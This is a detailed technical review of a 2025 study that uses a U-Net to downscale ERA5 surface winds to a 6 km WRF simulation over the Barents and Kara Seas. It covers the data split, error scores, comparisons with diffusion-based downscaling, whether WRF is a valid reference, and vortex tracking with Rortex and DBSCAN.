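In describing their method, Rezvov and colleagues give at least 150 epochs (passes through the training data), with an option to continue until the learning rate has fallen to one billionth. In describing the computing time, they call 150 the maximum, which matches the announced 17 hours. The ambiguity probably matters little, because Höhlein and colleagues also trained for 150 epochs and found that their networks had stopped improving after 50 to 60, although they started with a learning rate ten times higher.

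### Why the team divided the data by whole years

Neural networks can memorise their training examples, so a fair test needs weather the network was not trained on. Picking test hours at random would put near-copies of the test maps into the training data, because the map for 13:00 looks much like the map for 12:00, and weather in the region stays correlated for several days.

The Moscow team therefore kept whole years together, citing Höhlein and colleagues for the reasoning. They used the 61,368 hours from 2015 to 2021 for training, 2022 for validation, meaning checks during development, and 2023 for the final test. Whole years also give each set a full cycle of seasons, so the network isn't trained mostly on winters and then tested mostly on summers.

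The split is sound, but it leaves only one test year. If the weather takes about four days to become something new, that year's 8,760 hourly maps represent roughly 90 independent situations. Höhlein and colleagues got more out of less data by training each network three times, leaving out a different year each time, and combining the results. Repeating this with the Arctic data would show how much the scores depend on the weather of 2023.

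The division also affects how to read the comparisons with instruments. The February 2022 storm falls in the validation year, while the autumn 2020 wave measurements fall within the training period. The network never received any measurements, so it cannot have memorised them. But it had trained on WRF's winds for the same hours as the 2020 wave test, which makes it easier to match WRF in that test.

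One small data leak remains because the team calculated the means and standard deviations for rescaling from all the data used, apparently including the test year. The effect must be tiny, since this involves only two numbers per field.

### The simulation that serves as the answer

All the detail the network adds comes from WRF, so the simulation's set-up matters as much as the network's design. The team used WRF version 4.1, which is non-hydrostatic, meaning it calculates how air accelerates up and down. Hydrostatic models, including the one behind ERA5, assume that gravity and pressure balance vertically, which is less accurate on finer grids and steeper slopes.

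WRF's levels here run from about 30 m above the surface to 50 hPa, around 20 km up. Because the lowest level is above 10 m, WRF derives the 10 m wind with a formula for how wind changes close to the surface. Other formulas approximate processes too small for a 6 km grid, such as turbulence, individual convective clouds and the growth of snow and raindrops. Convection feeds polar mesocyclones, so the choice of convection formula can change how strong a simulated storm becomes. Different formulas would have given the network somewhat different winds to learn from.

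The authors cite Dong and colleagues (2018), who concluded that WRF simulates strong, steady surface winds in the Arctic well. Some of their colleagues have been more critical. *Towards the Statistical Correction of High-Resolution Weather Forecasts from the WRF Model* (Golikov, Krinitskiy and Vanovskiy, 2024) aimed to bring WRF's forecasts closer to ERA5 without losing their small-scale detail. The slides describe ERA5's temperatures as accurate but coarse, and WRF's as detailed but with systematic deviations. A year later, Golikov, Krinitskiy and colleagues (2025) proposed using ERA5, weather stations and satellite wind measurements to correct such errors over the Barents and Kara Seas. They attributed the errors to limited resolution, imperfect starting conditions and the formulas for small-scale processes.

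Krinitskiy has studied both problems, but the two projects work in opposite directions. The wind network moves ERA5 towards WRF everywhere. If WRF's winds are consistently too strong in some place, the network learns to make ERA5's winds too strong there, which improves its score against WRF.

A second complication comes from the American GFS analyses that drove WRF. Spectral nudging tied all features larger than 500 km to them. In their reply to the second reviewer, the authors explained that only the smaller disturbances are WRF's own product. The network's input, however, comes from the European ERA5. If g is the GFS wind, the difference that the network learns has two parts:

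y − x = (y − g) + (g − x)

The difference between the WRF winds and ERA5 has two parts: what WRF added to GFS, including the fine detail, and the disagreement between GFS and ERA5, which would exist even if both had the same grid. The network can learn this disagreement where it is consistent, for instance if GFS always has slightly stronger winds over the Kara Sea, and the result will look like a gain from downscaling. If the disagreement is irregular, as when the two analyses put a cyclone's centre 40 km apart on a particular day, the network cannot predict it from ERA5 alone. Such cases set a lower limit on the network's error. The consistent part may also change over the years, because GFS's operators upgrade their system while ERA5 uses one fixed version.

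The reviewer came close to this problem by asking why the team hadn't used WRF's initial data as the truth instead of its simulation. The team agreed that this was possible, but said they had chosen to test this particular pair of data sets and did not expect another pair to change the basic finding that networks can learn to turn coarse fields into fine ones. They are probably right about that, and the GFS analyses would have made a poor target anyway because they lack WRF's 6 km detail. Driving WRF with ERA5 would be a cleaner solution, because it would remove most of the second part of the difference and leave a task much closer to pure downscaling. The reviewer also asked whether the team had compared WRF's results with the data that drove it, but the team did not address this in their written reply.

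### Leaving out the mountains

Rezvov and colleagues left terrain and surface roughness out of the network's inputs, even though the bora depends on a mountain ridge. They did this to prevent overfitting over land, where the network would learn the training examples so closely that it performed worse on new ones. They also left out a land mask, a map that marks each point as land or sea. They argue that it would have been largely redundant because sea surface temperature is missing over land, which already shows where the land is.

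The worry stems from a 2021 paper, *Comparison of AI-Based Approaches for Statistical Downscaling of Surface Wind Fields*, in which Rezvov, Krinitskiy and colleagues compared several networks over the North Atlantic. The U-Net had the lowest overall error, but this was because it predicted wind better over the continents, which were not the focus of the study. Rezvov and colleagues repeated the point in slides from July 2022. A network can easily reduce its error over land, because hills and coasts alter the wind in much the same way every day, and a terrain map could skew its training further towards land. Even so, the 2021 paper suggested that fixed maps of this kind might help. The 2025 network uses more weather variables than its predecessor but still no fixed maps.

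Höhlein and colleagues, by contrast, found that maps of terrain height and coastline at the finer resolution improved all their non-linear networks when downscaling winds over the Alps and their surroundings from 31 to 9 km. Adding the maps let EnhanceNet, one of the deeper networks, match an elaborate set of linear regressions that had slightly outperformed it.

However, they trained on randomly placed patches of the region, so the terrain changed from one example to the next and the network could learn how mountains in general affect the wind. The Moscow network takes in the whole region every time, so its terrain map is identical in every training example and can only help it tell one place from another. Höhlein and colleagues left terrain out of their linear regressions for a similar reason. Each regression covered a single grid point, so its constant term could account for any fixed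 effect of the terrain there.

The Moscow network can place a bora on the correct slope without terrain data because its inputs contain indirect clues. The gap in the sea surface temperature data traces the outline of Novaya Zemlya, ERA5's winds reflect a low, smoothed version of its ridge, and the edges of the map give some indication of position. From seven years of examples, the network can learn that an easterly wind beside this coastline needs a large correction. Leaving out the terrain may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly within this region. Rezvov and colleagues report no run with terrain for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

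The network should make much larger errors outside the region it was trained on, such as on the coast of Greenland or along the Laptev Sea, because it would have no information about the height of the mountains there. It might add a bora beside a flat shore because the outline resembles Novaya Zemlya, or miss a strong downslope wind beside a shore with an unfamiliar outline. Höhlein and colleagues trained their networks on patches partly to prevent this reliance on location. To use the Moscow network in a new region, the team would need to run a WRF simulation of that region and retrain the network. The team acknowledged in a conference abstract, Rezvov, Krinitskiy and colleagues (2021), *Comparison of AI-based approaches for statistical downscaling of surface wind fields*, that statistical downscaling works only in places with a long enough record to establish the relationship. In the Arctic,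 the nine-year WRF simulation serves as that record.

### From the North Atlantic to the Arctic

The team first tried a different kind of network, SRGAN, which sharpens photographs. In *Downscaling of surface wind speed over the North Atlantic* (2020), Krinitskiy, Elizarov and colleagues set out to refine winds from a 77 km grid to a 14 km one. They rescaled sea-level pressure and the two wind components and fed them to SRGAN as the red, green and blue of a colour picture.

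SRGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates detailed maps, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real high-resolution maps. The first improves by producing maps that the second mistakes for real ones. This rewards realistic texture and so reduces the blurring that squared error causes. However, a realistic gust in the wrong place can pass as real just as easily as one in the right place. The 2020 results were preliminary, and the team judged them mostly by eye.

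The 2021 comparison took both its coarse and its fine maps from the Shirshov Institute's own reconstruction of North Atlantic weather. It measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), a typical error size that weights large misses heavily. Cubic interpolation, a smoother relative of the bilinear kind, had an RMSE of 1.44 m/s, compared with 1.32 for the U-Net and 1.88 for the GAN. For the strongest 5% of winds, interpolation was best at 1.90 m/s, followed by the U-Net at 1.97 and the GAN at 3.30. Yet the team considered the GAN the most promising, because it alone produced fine structure in the wind over the ocean. In the abstract of their December 2022 paper, Rezvov and colleagues concluded that no network had outperformed interpolation in quality.

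For the Barents and Kara Seas they nevertheless returned to the U-Net, with four more input fields (the two winds at 850 hPa and the two temperatures) and a 6 km target. They again took the coarse and fine maps from different sources, as in the 2021 abstract, which had paired an ECMWF reanalysis with the institute's simulation. This makes the task harder to interpret but more useful in practice, since ERA5 is what a user would have. Because the region, grid, inputs and target all changed at once, the better results in the Arctic do not show that the new network is better than the old one.

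### How much is new?

The 2025 design has much in common with that of Höhlein and colleagues. Both take coarse winds from ERA5, add a U-Net's output to an interpolated map, hold back whole years for testing, and train with Adam for 150 epochs without stopping early. On 2 June 2025, the second reviewer objected that the draft appeared to contain few new results. The reviewer wrote that the authors had not explained what they were proposing or how it differed from other people's work, and that machine learning had long been used to add detail to geophysical data. The reviewer had the same complaint about the vortex detection, which combined known methods.

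The first reviewer had been much kinder. In *Рецензия № 1* ("Review No. 1", 29 April), they considered the work new because it offered a more efficient way to obtain detailed wind data with limited computing power, and they recommended publication without major changes.

In their reply of 7 June, the authors thanked the second reviewer and said they had reworked the abstract and the conclusion. They did not contest the criticism or list new results. They also cut much of the background on Arctic weather and vortex methods, and added a column to the main table of scores comparing interpolated ERA5 with WRF. Readers need that column to tell whether the network improved on its input.

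The second reviewer had a point about the network, which is a competent use of an established method. The long WRF simulation of these two seas is more original, as is judging the network by the vortices in its maps as well as by average error. On 23 June the reviewer described the paper as substantially revised and recommended publishing it after further corrections. The journal accepted it five days later.

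## How closely do its winds match the reference simulation?

Rezvov and colleagues ran every hour of 2023 through the network and compared the results with WRF's maps for the same hours. Each map has 58,800 points, which gives more than 500 million comparisons for each variable. The network came closer to WRF than interpolated ERA5 did, but its typical error in surface wind was only about a fifth smaller.

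### Four measures of error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

MAE = average of |y − y*|

RMSE = √(average of (y − y*)²)

Here y is the WRF value and y* is the value under test. Four errors of 2 m/s each give an MAE and an RMSE of 2 m/s. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 m/s also give an MAE of 2 m/s, but their RMSE is 2.6 m/s. An RMSE much larger than the MAE means that a few errors are much larger than the rest. For errors that follow a bell curve, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE.

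The other two measures come from image processing. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the error with the largest value in the map:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(peak / RMSE)

The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Halving the RMSE adds 6 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns. A small window slides across both maps, and at each position the program calculates

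SSIM = (2mm* + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m² + m*² + C₁)(s² + s*² + C₂))

where m and m* are the average winds in the two windows, s and s* their standard deviations, and c the covariance, which is high when the two winds rise and fall at the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ only prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. A map with the right average and the right pattern but half the contrast scores about 0.8.

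In a 2024 review of error measures, Rezvov and colleagues list several doubts about SSIM: its window size is arbitrary, it is mathematically tied to the squared error it is supposed to improve on, and it imitates human vision less well than its inventors hoped. They also note that one measure is often not enough, which is a good reason to look at all four.

### The scores for 2023

The team scored all three versions of the network. MSE-all was trained on all seven fields, MSE-UV850 on wind at 10 m and at 850 hPa, and MSE-UV on wind at 10 m only.

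| Compared with WRF, 2023 | Interpolated ERA5 | MSE-all | MSE-UV850 | MSE-UV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface wind, RMSE (m/s) | 1.743 | 1.470 | **1.409** | 1.442 |
| Surface wind, MAE (m/s) | 1.112 | 1.088 | **1.045** | 1.060 |
| Surface wind, PSNR (dB) | 19.001 | 21.010 | 21.960 | **22.571** |
| Surface wind, SSIM | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.404 | **0.438** |
| 850 hPa wind, RMSE (m/s) | 2.205 | 2.185 | **2.059** | 2.717 |
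| 850 hPa wind, MAE (m/s) | 1.756 | 1.684 | **1.583** | 2.041 |
| 850 hPa wind, PSNR (dB) | 16.739 | 17.859 | 20.610 | **20.694** |
| 850 hPa wind, SSIM | 0.276 | 0.290 | **0.307** | 0.227 |
| Air temperature, RMSE (°C) | 3.059 | **2.309** | 5.790 | 7.868 |
| Sea-level pressure, RMSE (hPa) | 1.657 | **0.908** | 3.210 | 3.471 |

MSE-UV850, the version the team went on to use, lowers the surface RMSE by 19% but the MAE by only 6%. RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, so the network mostly reduces the large errors and does little about the ordinary ones. The ratio of surface RMSE to MAE falls from 1.57 for interpolated ERA5, whose errors include many very large ones, to 1.35 for the network.

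At 850 hPa the ratio for interpolated ERA5 is 1.26, close to that of a bell curve, and the network reduces RMSE by 7% and MAE by 10%. Very large errors therefore occur mainly in the surface wind. They are most likely on mountain slopes and coasts, where ERA5's smoothed terrain repeatedly gives the wrong wind and a network can easily learn the correction. The scores seem to cover the whole region, including land, and in the team's earlier comparison of networks over the North Atlantic, the U-Net led because of its results over the continents. A separate score for the open sea would show whether that has happened again, but Rezvov and colleagues don't give one.

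Interpolation is also an easy baseline to beat. Höhlein and colleagues compared their networks with linear regressions as well, which can correct a steady local error. It is unknown how much of the 19% a simple regression would have achieved in the Arctic.

Other networks have achieved far larger gains. In *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) made global wind maps five times finer and reduced the RMSE in wind speed from 0.560 m/s for interpolation to 0.152 m/s, or by 73%. But they made the coarse input maps by averaging the fine ones, so the two differed only in fine detail. The fine maps also came from ERA5, at about 25 km spacing, and contain much less of the small-scale variation that makes wind hard to reproduce.

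The Moscow network's task is harder because its input and target also differ in their large-scale weather. *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) makes the same distinction for a network that refines ERA5 to 2.2 km over Italy. That network must correct large-scale biases as well as create small-scale features, even though ERA5 drove the fine simulation used to train it.

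### Better wind, worse temperature

The version with the lowest wind error has nearly twice the temperature and pressure error of interpolated ERA5. Its temperature RMSE is 5.790 °C, against 3.059 °C for interpolated ERA5, and its pressure RMSE is 3.210 hPa, against 1.657 hPa.

This happens because the training program changes a weight only if the change affects the loss. In MSE-UV850 the loss includes only wind, so the last-layer weights that produce the temperature and pressure corrections stay at their random starting values. The program then adds these meaningless corrections to ERA5 values that were already reasonably good.

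A user can easily avoid the damage by discarding those outputs and keeping ERA5's own temperature and pressure. But ship icing depends on temperature as well as wind, so anyone calculating it would have to combine fields from two sources or use MSE-all. That version lowers the temperature error by 25% and the pressure error by 45%. It also achieves most of the gain in surface wind (16% in RMSE), but almost none at 850 hPa.

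The large improvement in pressure accuracy is a little suspicious, because sea-level pressure varies smoothly and a finer grid adds little detail. The network more probably learned consistent differences between the two data sets, such as how each converts pressure on high ground to sea level. Some of the improvement in wind may have a similar cause.

Rezvov and colleagues rank MSE-UV850 first and write that MSE-UV is inferior even for surface wind, the only thing it was trained on. MSE-UV's surface RMSE and MAE are worse, but only by 2% and 1%. Those differences are too small to show which model is better, given a single test year and no repeated training runs. MSE-UV has the better surface PSNR and SSIM.

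The PSNR scores need some caution because at 850 hPa MSE-UV has the worst RMSE but the best PSNR. The two measures would rank the versions in nearly the same order if PSNR were calculated with the same peak wind for each. Perhaps the team took the peak from each version's own maps, so that exaggerated winds raised the score, or perhaps averaging the decibels over separate hours changed the order. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. SSIM is therefore a better reason to doubt the ranking. On SSIM, MSE-UV's lead at the surface (0.438 against 0.404) is larger than the difference between interpolation and MSE-UV850.

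MSE-UV850 still makes sense for this study because the team wanted to look for vortices at 850 hPa, where MSE-UV is worse than interpolation by RMSE, MAE and SSIM. Someone who needs only the wind at 10 m might reasonably choose differently.

### What the energy spectrum adds

The team also calculated the kinetic energy spectrum, E(k), because none of these scores directly measures how much fine detail a map contains. A mathematical transform splits the wind map into waves of different lengths, and E(k) is the energy in the waves of each length. The wavenumber k is the inverse of the wavelength, so large cyclones appear at low k and narrow jets and small vortices at high k.

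A grid needs at least two points per wavelength to represent a wave, so the 6 km maps can hold waves as short as 12 km, while ERA5's 31 km grid stops at about 62 km. Interpolating ERA5 to a finer grid adds points but no real shorter waves, and weather models also damp waves somewhat longer than the grid's limit. The spectrum of interpolated ERA5 should therefore fall well below WRF's at short wavelengths (high k).

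For 2023, the network's curve lies closer to WRF's than ERA5's does, especially at high k. Rezvov and colleagues conclude that the network adds fine structure. They found the same shift in a rectangle marked out for the Novaya Zemlya bora of February 2022. They present both results as graphs and don't say what share of the missing energy the network restored.

A spectrum doesn't show where gusts occur, so a program that added random gusts of the right size and strength to the ERA5 map could match WRF's spectrum perfectly. But those gusts would raise the RMSE, because they would add new errors without correcting existing ones. The network's RMSE fell while its fine-scale energy rose, so a good part of the new detail is probably in the right place.

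### A storm that could be in five places

When the position of a detail is uncertain, however, training on squared error favours a blurred map. Suppose the wind is 10 m/s along a row of five points, except at one, where a small storm raises it to 20 m/s. The coarse map shows that such a storm is likely but not where, and each point is equally probable. The table gives the errors of three possible maps, averaged over the storm's five possible positions.

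| Map | MAE, m/s | RMSE, m/s | Strongest wind, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storm, 10 m/s everywhere | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Storm at one guessed point | 3.2 | 5.7 | 20 |
| Blurred storm, 12 m/s everywhere | 3.2 | 4.0 | 12 |

The guess is completely right one time in five. The other four times, it is off by 10 m/s both where it put the storm and where the storm really was. The blurred map is never right, but its largest error is 8 m/s, which gives it the lowest RMSE. No other single map would do better, because the average of all the possibilities always has the smallest expected squared error.

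The blurred map is less useful to a ship than the guessed one. It shows 12 m/s, below the 15 m/s that defines a polar low, although the wind is 20 m/s somewhere in the row. The guessed map at least shows that a storm of that strength exists.

The example may also explain part of the gap between the 19% reduction in RMSE and the 6% reduction in MAE. Predicting the blurred storm instead of no storm lowers the RMSE by 11% but raises the MAE by 60%, because four quiet points now have slightly too much wind. A network that blurs storms in some places and corrects steady errors in others would lower the RMSE noticeably and the MAE only slightly.

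### Drawing several possible maps

Generative downscaling avoids the blur by producing a set of sharp maps, each a plausible version of the weather. The usual tool is now the diffusion model. In training, the program adds random noise to a detailed map in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new map, the program starts from noise and removes it step by step, using the coarse map as a guide. Different starting noise gives a different map. For the five-point storm, an ideal model would put the storm at each point in a fifth of its maps.

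The design most relevant to the Arctic network is CorrDiff, which researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA developed with Taiwan's weather service. Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, first tried to generate the detailed maps directly with a diffusion model, but training was slow and the results were incoherent. They then divided the work in two:

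detailed map = average of the possible maps + random remainder

A U-Net predicts the average, much as the Moscow network does, and a diffusion model generates the remainder. The remainder varies less than the full map, which makes it easier to learn.

CorrDiff was trained on three years of data to turn ERA5 maps into 2 km WRF maps of the area around Taiwan. It then generated 32 maps for each of 205 randomly chosen hours of 2021. The MAE for the eastward wind at 10 m was 1.17 m/s for interpolated ERA5, 1.14 for a random forest (a simpler statistical method that processes one point at a time), 1.10 for the U-Net and 1.08 for the average of the 32 maps. The U-Net's MAE was 6% lower than that of interpolation, the same reduction as the Moscow network achieved for wind speed. So the small improvement in the Arctic is probably normal for this kind of network.

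To judge the whole set of maps, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |map − answer| − ½ × average |map − another map|

The second term lowers the CRPS when the maps differ from one another, so a set of maps can score better than its members do individually. For a single map the second term is zero, and the CRPS equals the MAE. In the five-point example, the five sharp maps together score 1.6 m/s, better than any map in the table. Over Taiwan, CorrDiff scored 0.86 m/s, against 1.10 for the U-Net, and CorrDiff was better in all 205 hours.

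The diffusion step also restored much of the wind energy that the U-Net had lost at scales of 10 to 200 km, a range that includes the smaller polar mesocyclones. But it hardly changed the overall distribution of wind speeds, so the frequency of strong winds became no more realistic. The 32 maps also resembled one another too closely, and WRF's value often fell outside their range, so a forecaster who relied on their spread would be too confident. Mardani and colleagues add that 205 hours are too few to judge rare extremes.

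Researchers have since applied the method to other regions. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) extends CorrDiff to winds and temperatures higher in the atmosphere. Its U-Net predicts the difference from a bilinear interpolation instead of the full map, and the researchers found that this sped up training and improved accuracy. The Moscow team built its network the same way. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) uses the same two-step design for maps of the sea.

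*Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) uses ERA5 as input, like the Arctic work, but takes its fine maps from CERRA, a European reanalysis with a grid spacing of about 5 km. CERRA is a better-founded target than a free-running simulation because it combines a regional model with observations. But its coverage ends at 72° north and 45° east, which leaves out Novaya Zemlya and the Kara Sea.

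Generative models need a lot of computation because each map takes several passes through the network and a useful set needs many maps. The Italian project therefore tested its model on only 5% of the data, and Yu and colleagues cite lower computation as an advantage of their single-pass network. Generative models can also produce a convincing storm that the input data don't support, so testing them in regions outside their training data is important. *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models* (2025) sets up such a test, with training in central Europe and testing in northern Scandinavia and in Iberia and Morocco.

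The Moscow U-Net could serve as the first half of a CorrDiff-type system for the Barents and Kara Seas, so a diffusion step would be a natural addition. Users could then estimate the chance that the wind at a platform exceeds 25 m/s. The present network gives them a single wind speed, which is likely to be too low when the wind is that strong.

### Can a simulation serve as the truth?

Every score in the 2023 test is based on the assumption that WRF is correct. In *Рецензия № 2*, the journal's reviewer questioned this, asking why the team had not used the data that started WRF as the truth and whether anyone had checked WRF on the reanalysis grid. The reviewer also asked how accurately WRF and the network reproduce polar mesocyclones.

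The revised paper describes the simulation more fully and cites earlier studies to support it. In one of them, Gavrikov and Gulev (2020) found that WRF agreed well with observations of precipitation, cyclones and surface wind.

Their reply is a fair defence of the method, but WRF's general record does not show how accurate this nine-year run is over these two seas, and the accuracy of the winds depends on that.

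The network's wind speeds can be closer to WRF than ERA5's are, yet further from the real wind. Suppose the real wind at some point is 15 m/s, ERA5 gives 14 m/s and WRF gives 19 m/s. If the network gives 17.5 m/s, its error against WRF is 1.5 m/s, compared with 5 m/s for ERA5. But its error against the real wind is 2.5 m/s, compared with 1 m/s for ERA5. This would count as a large improvement in the 2023 test, even though the network had made the map less accurate at that point.

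Myslenkov and Platonov (2023), in *Evaluation of the Wind Speed and Wave Heights Simulation*, ran another regional model, COSMO-CLM, over the Kara Sea and compared its winds with readings from 14 weather stations. Like the Moscow team, they used spectral nudging to hold the large weather systems in place. Even so, ERA5's winds were closer to the measurements than those from the best COSMO-CLM runs at about 3 km grid spacing.

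| RMSE against 14 stations, m/s | September–October 2012 | August–September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| Best 3 km run, with nudging | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| Best 3 km run, without nudging | 2.75 | 2.82 |

Myslenkov and Platonov give two reasons. First, ERA5 takes in observations throughout, including satellite winds over the sea, while the regional model received only reanalysis data. This would mean that the fine maps really are less accurate in some respects, and that the WRF simulation has the same weakness, because nobody corrected its small-scale winds with measurements. Second, a detailed model may reproduce a strong wind correctly but put it slightly in the wrong place, which counts as two errors. The fine maps could therefore be more useful than their scores suggest.

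Evidence from a different kind of high-resolution dataset is more encouraging. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that CARRA, the 2.5 km Arctic reanalysis, matched station winds better than ERA5 did, though CARRA's extra observations may account for part of the difference. The WRF run itself has published scores from only three stations, during the storm of February 2022, and at two of them its winds were further from the measurements than ERA5's.

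The network copies WRF's consistent errors, but it can't learn errors that are unpredictable from the ERA5 map. If WRF misplaces a squall and nothing in the map explains why, the network will smooth out that mistake. The network could therefore match real measurements better than WRF does, but the 2023 scores would count its difference from WRF as an error.

This also means that a perfect score was never possible. Even two WRF runs from slightly different starting conditions would disagree, since small vortices would form in different places. The difference between two such runs would show how close an RMSE of 1.409 m/s is to the best achievable, but the team did not measure it. The RMSE is smaller than the error of about 2.2 m/s that the COSMO-CLM runs showed against stations, although station readings include very local effects that no grid can capture.

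The comparison shows that the network can partly replace WRF. Someone who already trusts WRF for a purpose, such as a first survey of wind turbine sites, can use the scores to decide whether the network, which needs less computing, is good enough. Determining what the winds actually were requires measurements.

*KiloDA* (2026) trains a diffusion model on WRF winds, then uses weather station readings to steer the maps the model generates. The model learns from WRF what detailed wind fields look like, and the station readings help determine which possible field fits the hour in question. In the Barents and Kara Seas, stations are few and mostly on the coast, so satellite winds would have to provide much of this guidance offshore.

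## Does it reproduce storms, or only add detail?

Point-by-point scores are a poor guide here because they can penalise a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place more than a map with no storm at all. Rezvov and colleagues therefore also searched the maps for vortices and compared their number and winds. They then examined a few days in February 2022, when a polar mesocyclone and the bora arrived almost together. In both tests the network came closer to WRF than ERA5 did. But the vortex test compares only totals and overall distributions, so it can't show whether the network placed individual storms correctly.

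### Separating rotation from shear

The team looked for coherent vortices, connected regions of rotating air that last long enough to track from one hourly map to the next. In *Рецензия № 1*, the journal's first reviewer asked whether polar mesocyclones and the bora count as coherent structures. A mesocyclone counts because it keeps rotating as a unit for hours. The bora is a jet that blows in roughly one direction, so a search for vortices cannot show whether the network reproduces it, and the team examined it separately.

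The usual measure of rotation is vorticity:

ζ = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

Here u is the eastward wind and v the northward wind. The first term is the rate at which the northward wind changes towards the east, and the second is the rate at which the eastward wind changes towards the north. Vorticity is high inside a vortex and also in shear, where the air moves in straight lines but one strip moves faster than the next, as at the edge of a bora. A search based on vorticity alone would falsely detect vortices all along that edge.

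Rortex, a measure that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the shear. At each point, the program arranges the wind's rates of change in a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the flow stretches and turns. Where the air really rotates, two of the eigenvalues are complex, and their imaginary part gives the strength of the rotation. The third is real, and the direction that belongs to it is the axis of rotation. For horizontal wind at a single height, the axis is vertical and the result simplifies to

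R = |ζ| − D

D = √((∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² + (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)²)

D is the deformation, the rate at which the flow distorts a patch of air. If D is at least as large as the vorticity, R is zero. Otherwise R has the same sign as the vorticity, which the program can use to distinguish cyclones from anticyclones, which rotate the other way. The three invented cases below have the same vorticity but very different values of R.

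| Change in wind over 30 km, m/s | Pure rotation | Mixture | Pure shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in eastward wind towards the north | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rise in northward wind towards the east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Vorticity, ζ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deformation, D | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Rortex, R | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Rortex measures only the part of the motion that resembles a turning solid disc, so it identifies the core of a vortex. A cyclone's strongest winds often blow around or outside the core. In their first draft, Rezvov and colleagues used a further method to estimate each vortex's boundary and radius. When the second reviewer asked them to justify this method and measure how well it worked, they removed it, explaining that they did not go on to assess the vortices' sizes. The published test therefore covers the number of vortices and their winds, but not their sizes.

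The same reviewer also objected in *Рецензия № 2* that the team calculated Rortex from the wind at 850 hPa, 1 to 1.5 km up, although the paper's title and conclusion are about near-surface wind. The team replied that they used the 850 hPa wind only as an aid, and that their more demanding checks, including the vortex statistics, relied on the surface wind.

The reply is right about the wind speeds that the team recorded for each vortex, which come from the surface, but not about the vortex counts. Those depend entirely on the wind at 850 hPa, and a vortex at that height may have little effect on a ship below it.

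### From points to tracks

Rortex gives a value at every grid point. The program then groups the rotating points using DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, and treats cyclonic and anticyclonic points separately. A rotating point is a core point if at least 20 rotating points, including itself, lie within 5 grid cells (30 km). A full circle of that radius contains 81 grid points, so about a quarter of them must be rotating. Core points within 30 km of each other join the same group, along with any other rotating points within 30 km of one of them. The program ignores the remaining rotating points as noise.

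It then discards groups of fewer than 40 points, a rule the team took from earlier work by Koshkina, Gavrikov and Gulev. Forty points cover 1,440 km², the area of a circle 43 km across. The team also left out a strip 5 points wide along each edge of the map, where the results are unreliable.

To follow a vortex, the program finds the point in the group where Rortex is strongest. In the next hourly map, it finds the nearest local peak within 1.5 times the group's effective radius and treats that as the same vortex. It repeats this hour by hour and keeps only tracks with at least three time steps. At every step, it records the median wind speed in the group and the 95th percentile, the speed that only the windiest 5% of points exceed.

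A large cyclone is easy to track this way. It is at least 500 km across and moves 40–70 km in an hour, so its positions in successive maps overlap almost completely. A mesocyclone changes direction more often and can travel a distance similar to its own size in little more than an hour. The smallest permitted group has a radius of about 21 km, which gives a search distance of 32 km. A wind of 15 m/s would carry such a vortex 54 km in an hour, and the program would lose track of it. At that speed, a vortex needs to be about 72 km across for the program to track it.

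When the program loses a vortex, it may start a new track for it or jump to a neighbouring vortex, so a single real vortex can be counted twice or not at all. All three data sets went through the same procedure, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but the totals are not exact counts of real vortices.

### What the totals can show

For the test year 2023, Rezvov and colleagues found 28,672 tracks in WRF, 15,193 in interpolated ERA5 (47% fewer than WRF) and 29,435 in the network's maps (2.7% more than WRF). They concluded that ERA5 contains only about half of the small-scale vortex activity in this part of the Arctic.

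Some of that shortfall is inevitable because the smallest vortex the program accepts covers one and a half ERA5 cells, far too few for ERA5's model to have produced it. WRF's total is also simulated, not measured, and depends partly on how the model handles convection. The group's published descriptions of this differ. Rezvov and colleagues list a formula for convective clouds, while Koshkina and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same nine-year simulation, write that they used none because the grid was fine enough.

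The period is also uncertain. Rezvov and Krinitskiy's July 2025 slides give the same three totals but label them 2022–2023. WRF produced about 79 tracks a day if the paper's period is right, or about 39 if the slides' is.

Either way, very few of these can be polar lows. Polar mesocyclones of any strength appear over the Barents Sea on only one or two days a month in the cold season. The program counts any rotation, however weak, in either direction, in any season, and over land or sea, with no minimum wind speed. A track may cover just three hourly maps, a much shorter time than a typical polar mesocyclone lasts. Many tracks are probably weak eddies behind mountains and capes, or small swirls within larger weather systems. The team's written reply to the second reviewer did not address the question about how accurately WRF and the network reproduce polar mesocyclones in particular.

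Nor do similar totals mean that the vortices are the same ones. The network could match nearly all of WRF's tracks or none of them and still have 29,435. To find out, the team would have to pair the tracks, for example by requiring two vortices to rotate in the same direction and lie within 50 km of each other at the same hour. Two simple measures would then describe the result:

hit rate = matched tracks / all WRF tracks

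false-alarm ratio = unmatched network tracks / all network tracks

The table shows what they would be for three invented numbers of matches.

| Matched tracks (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 98% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 70% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 66% |

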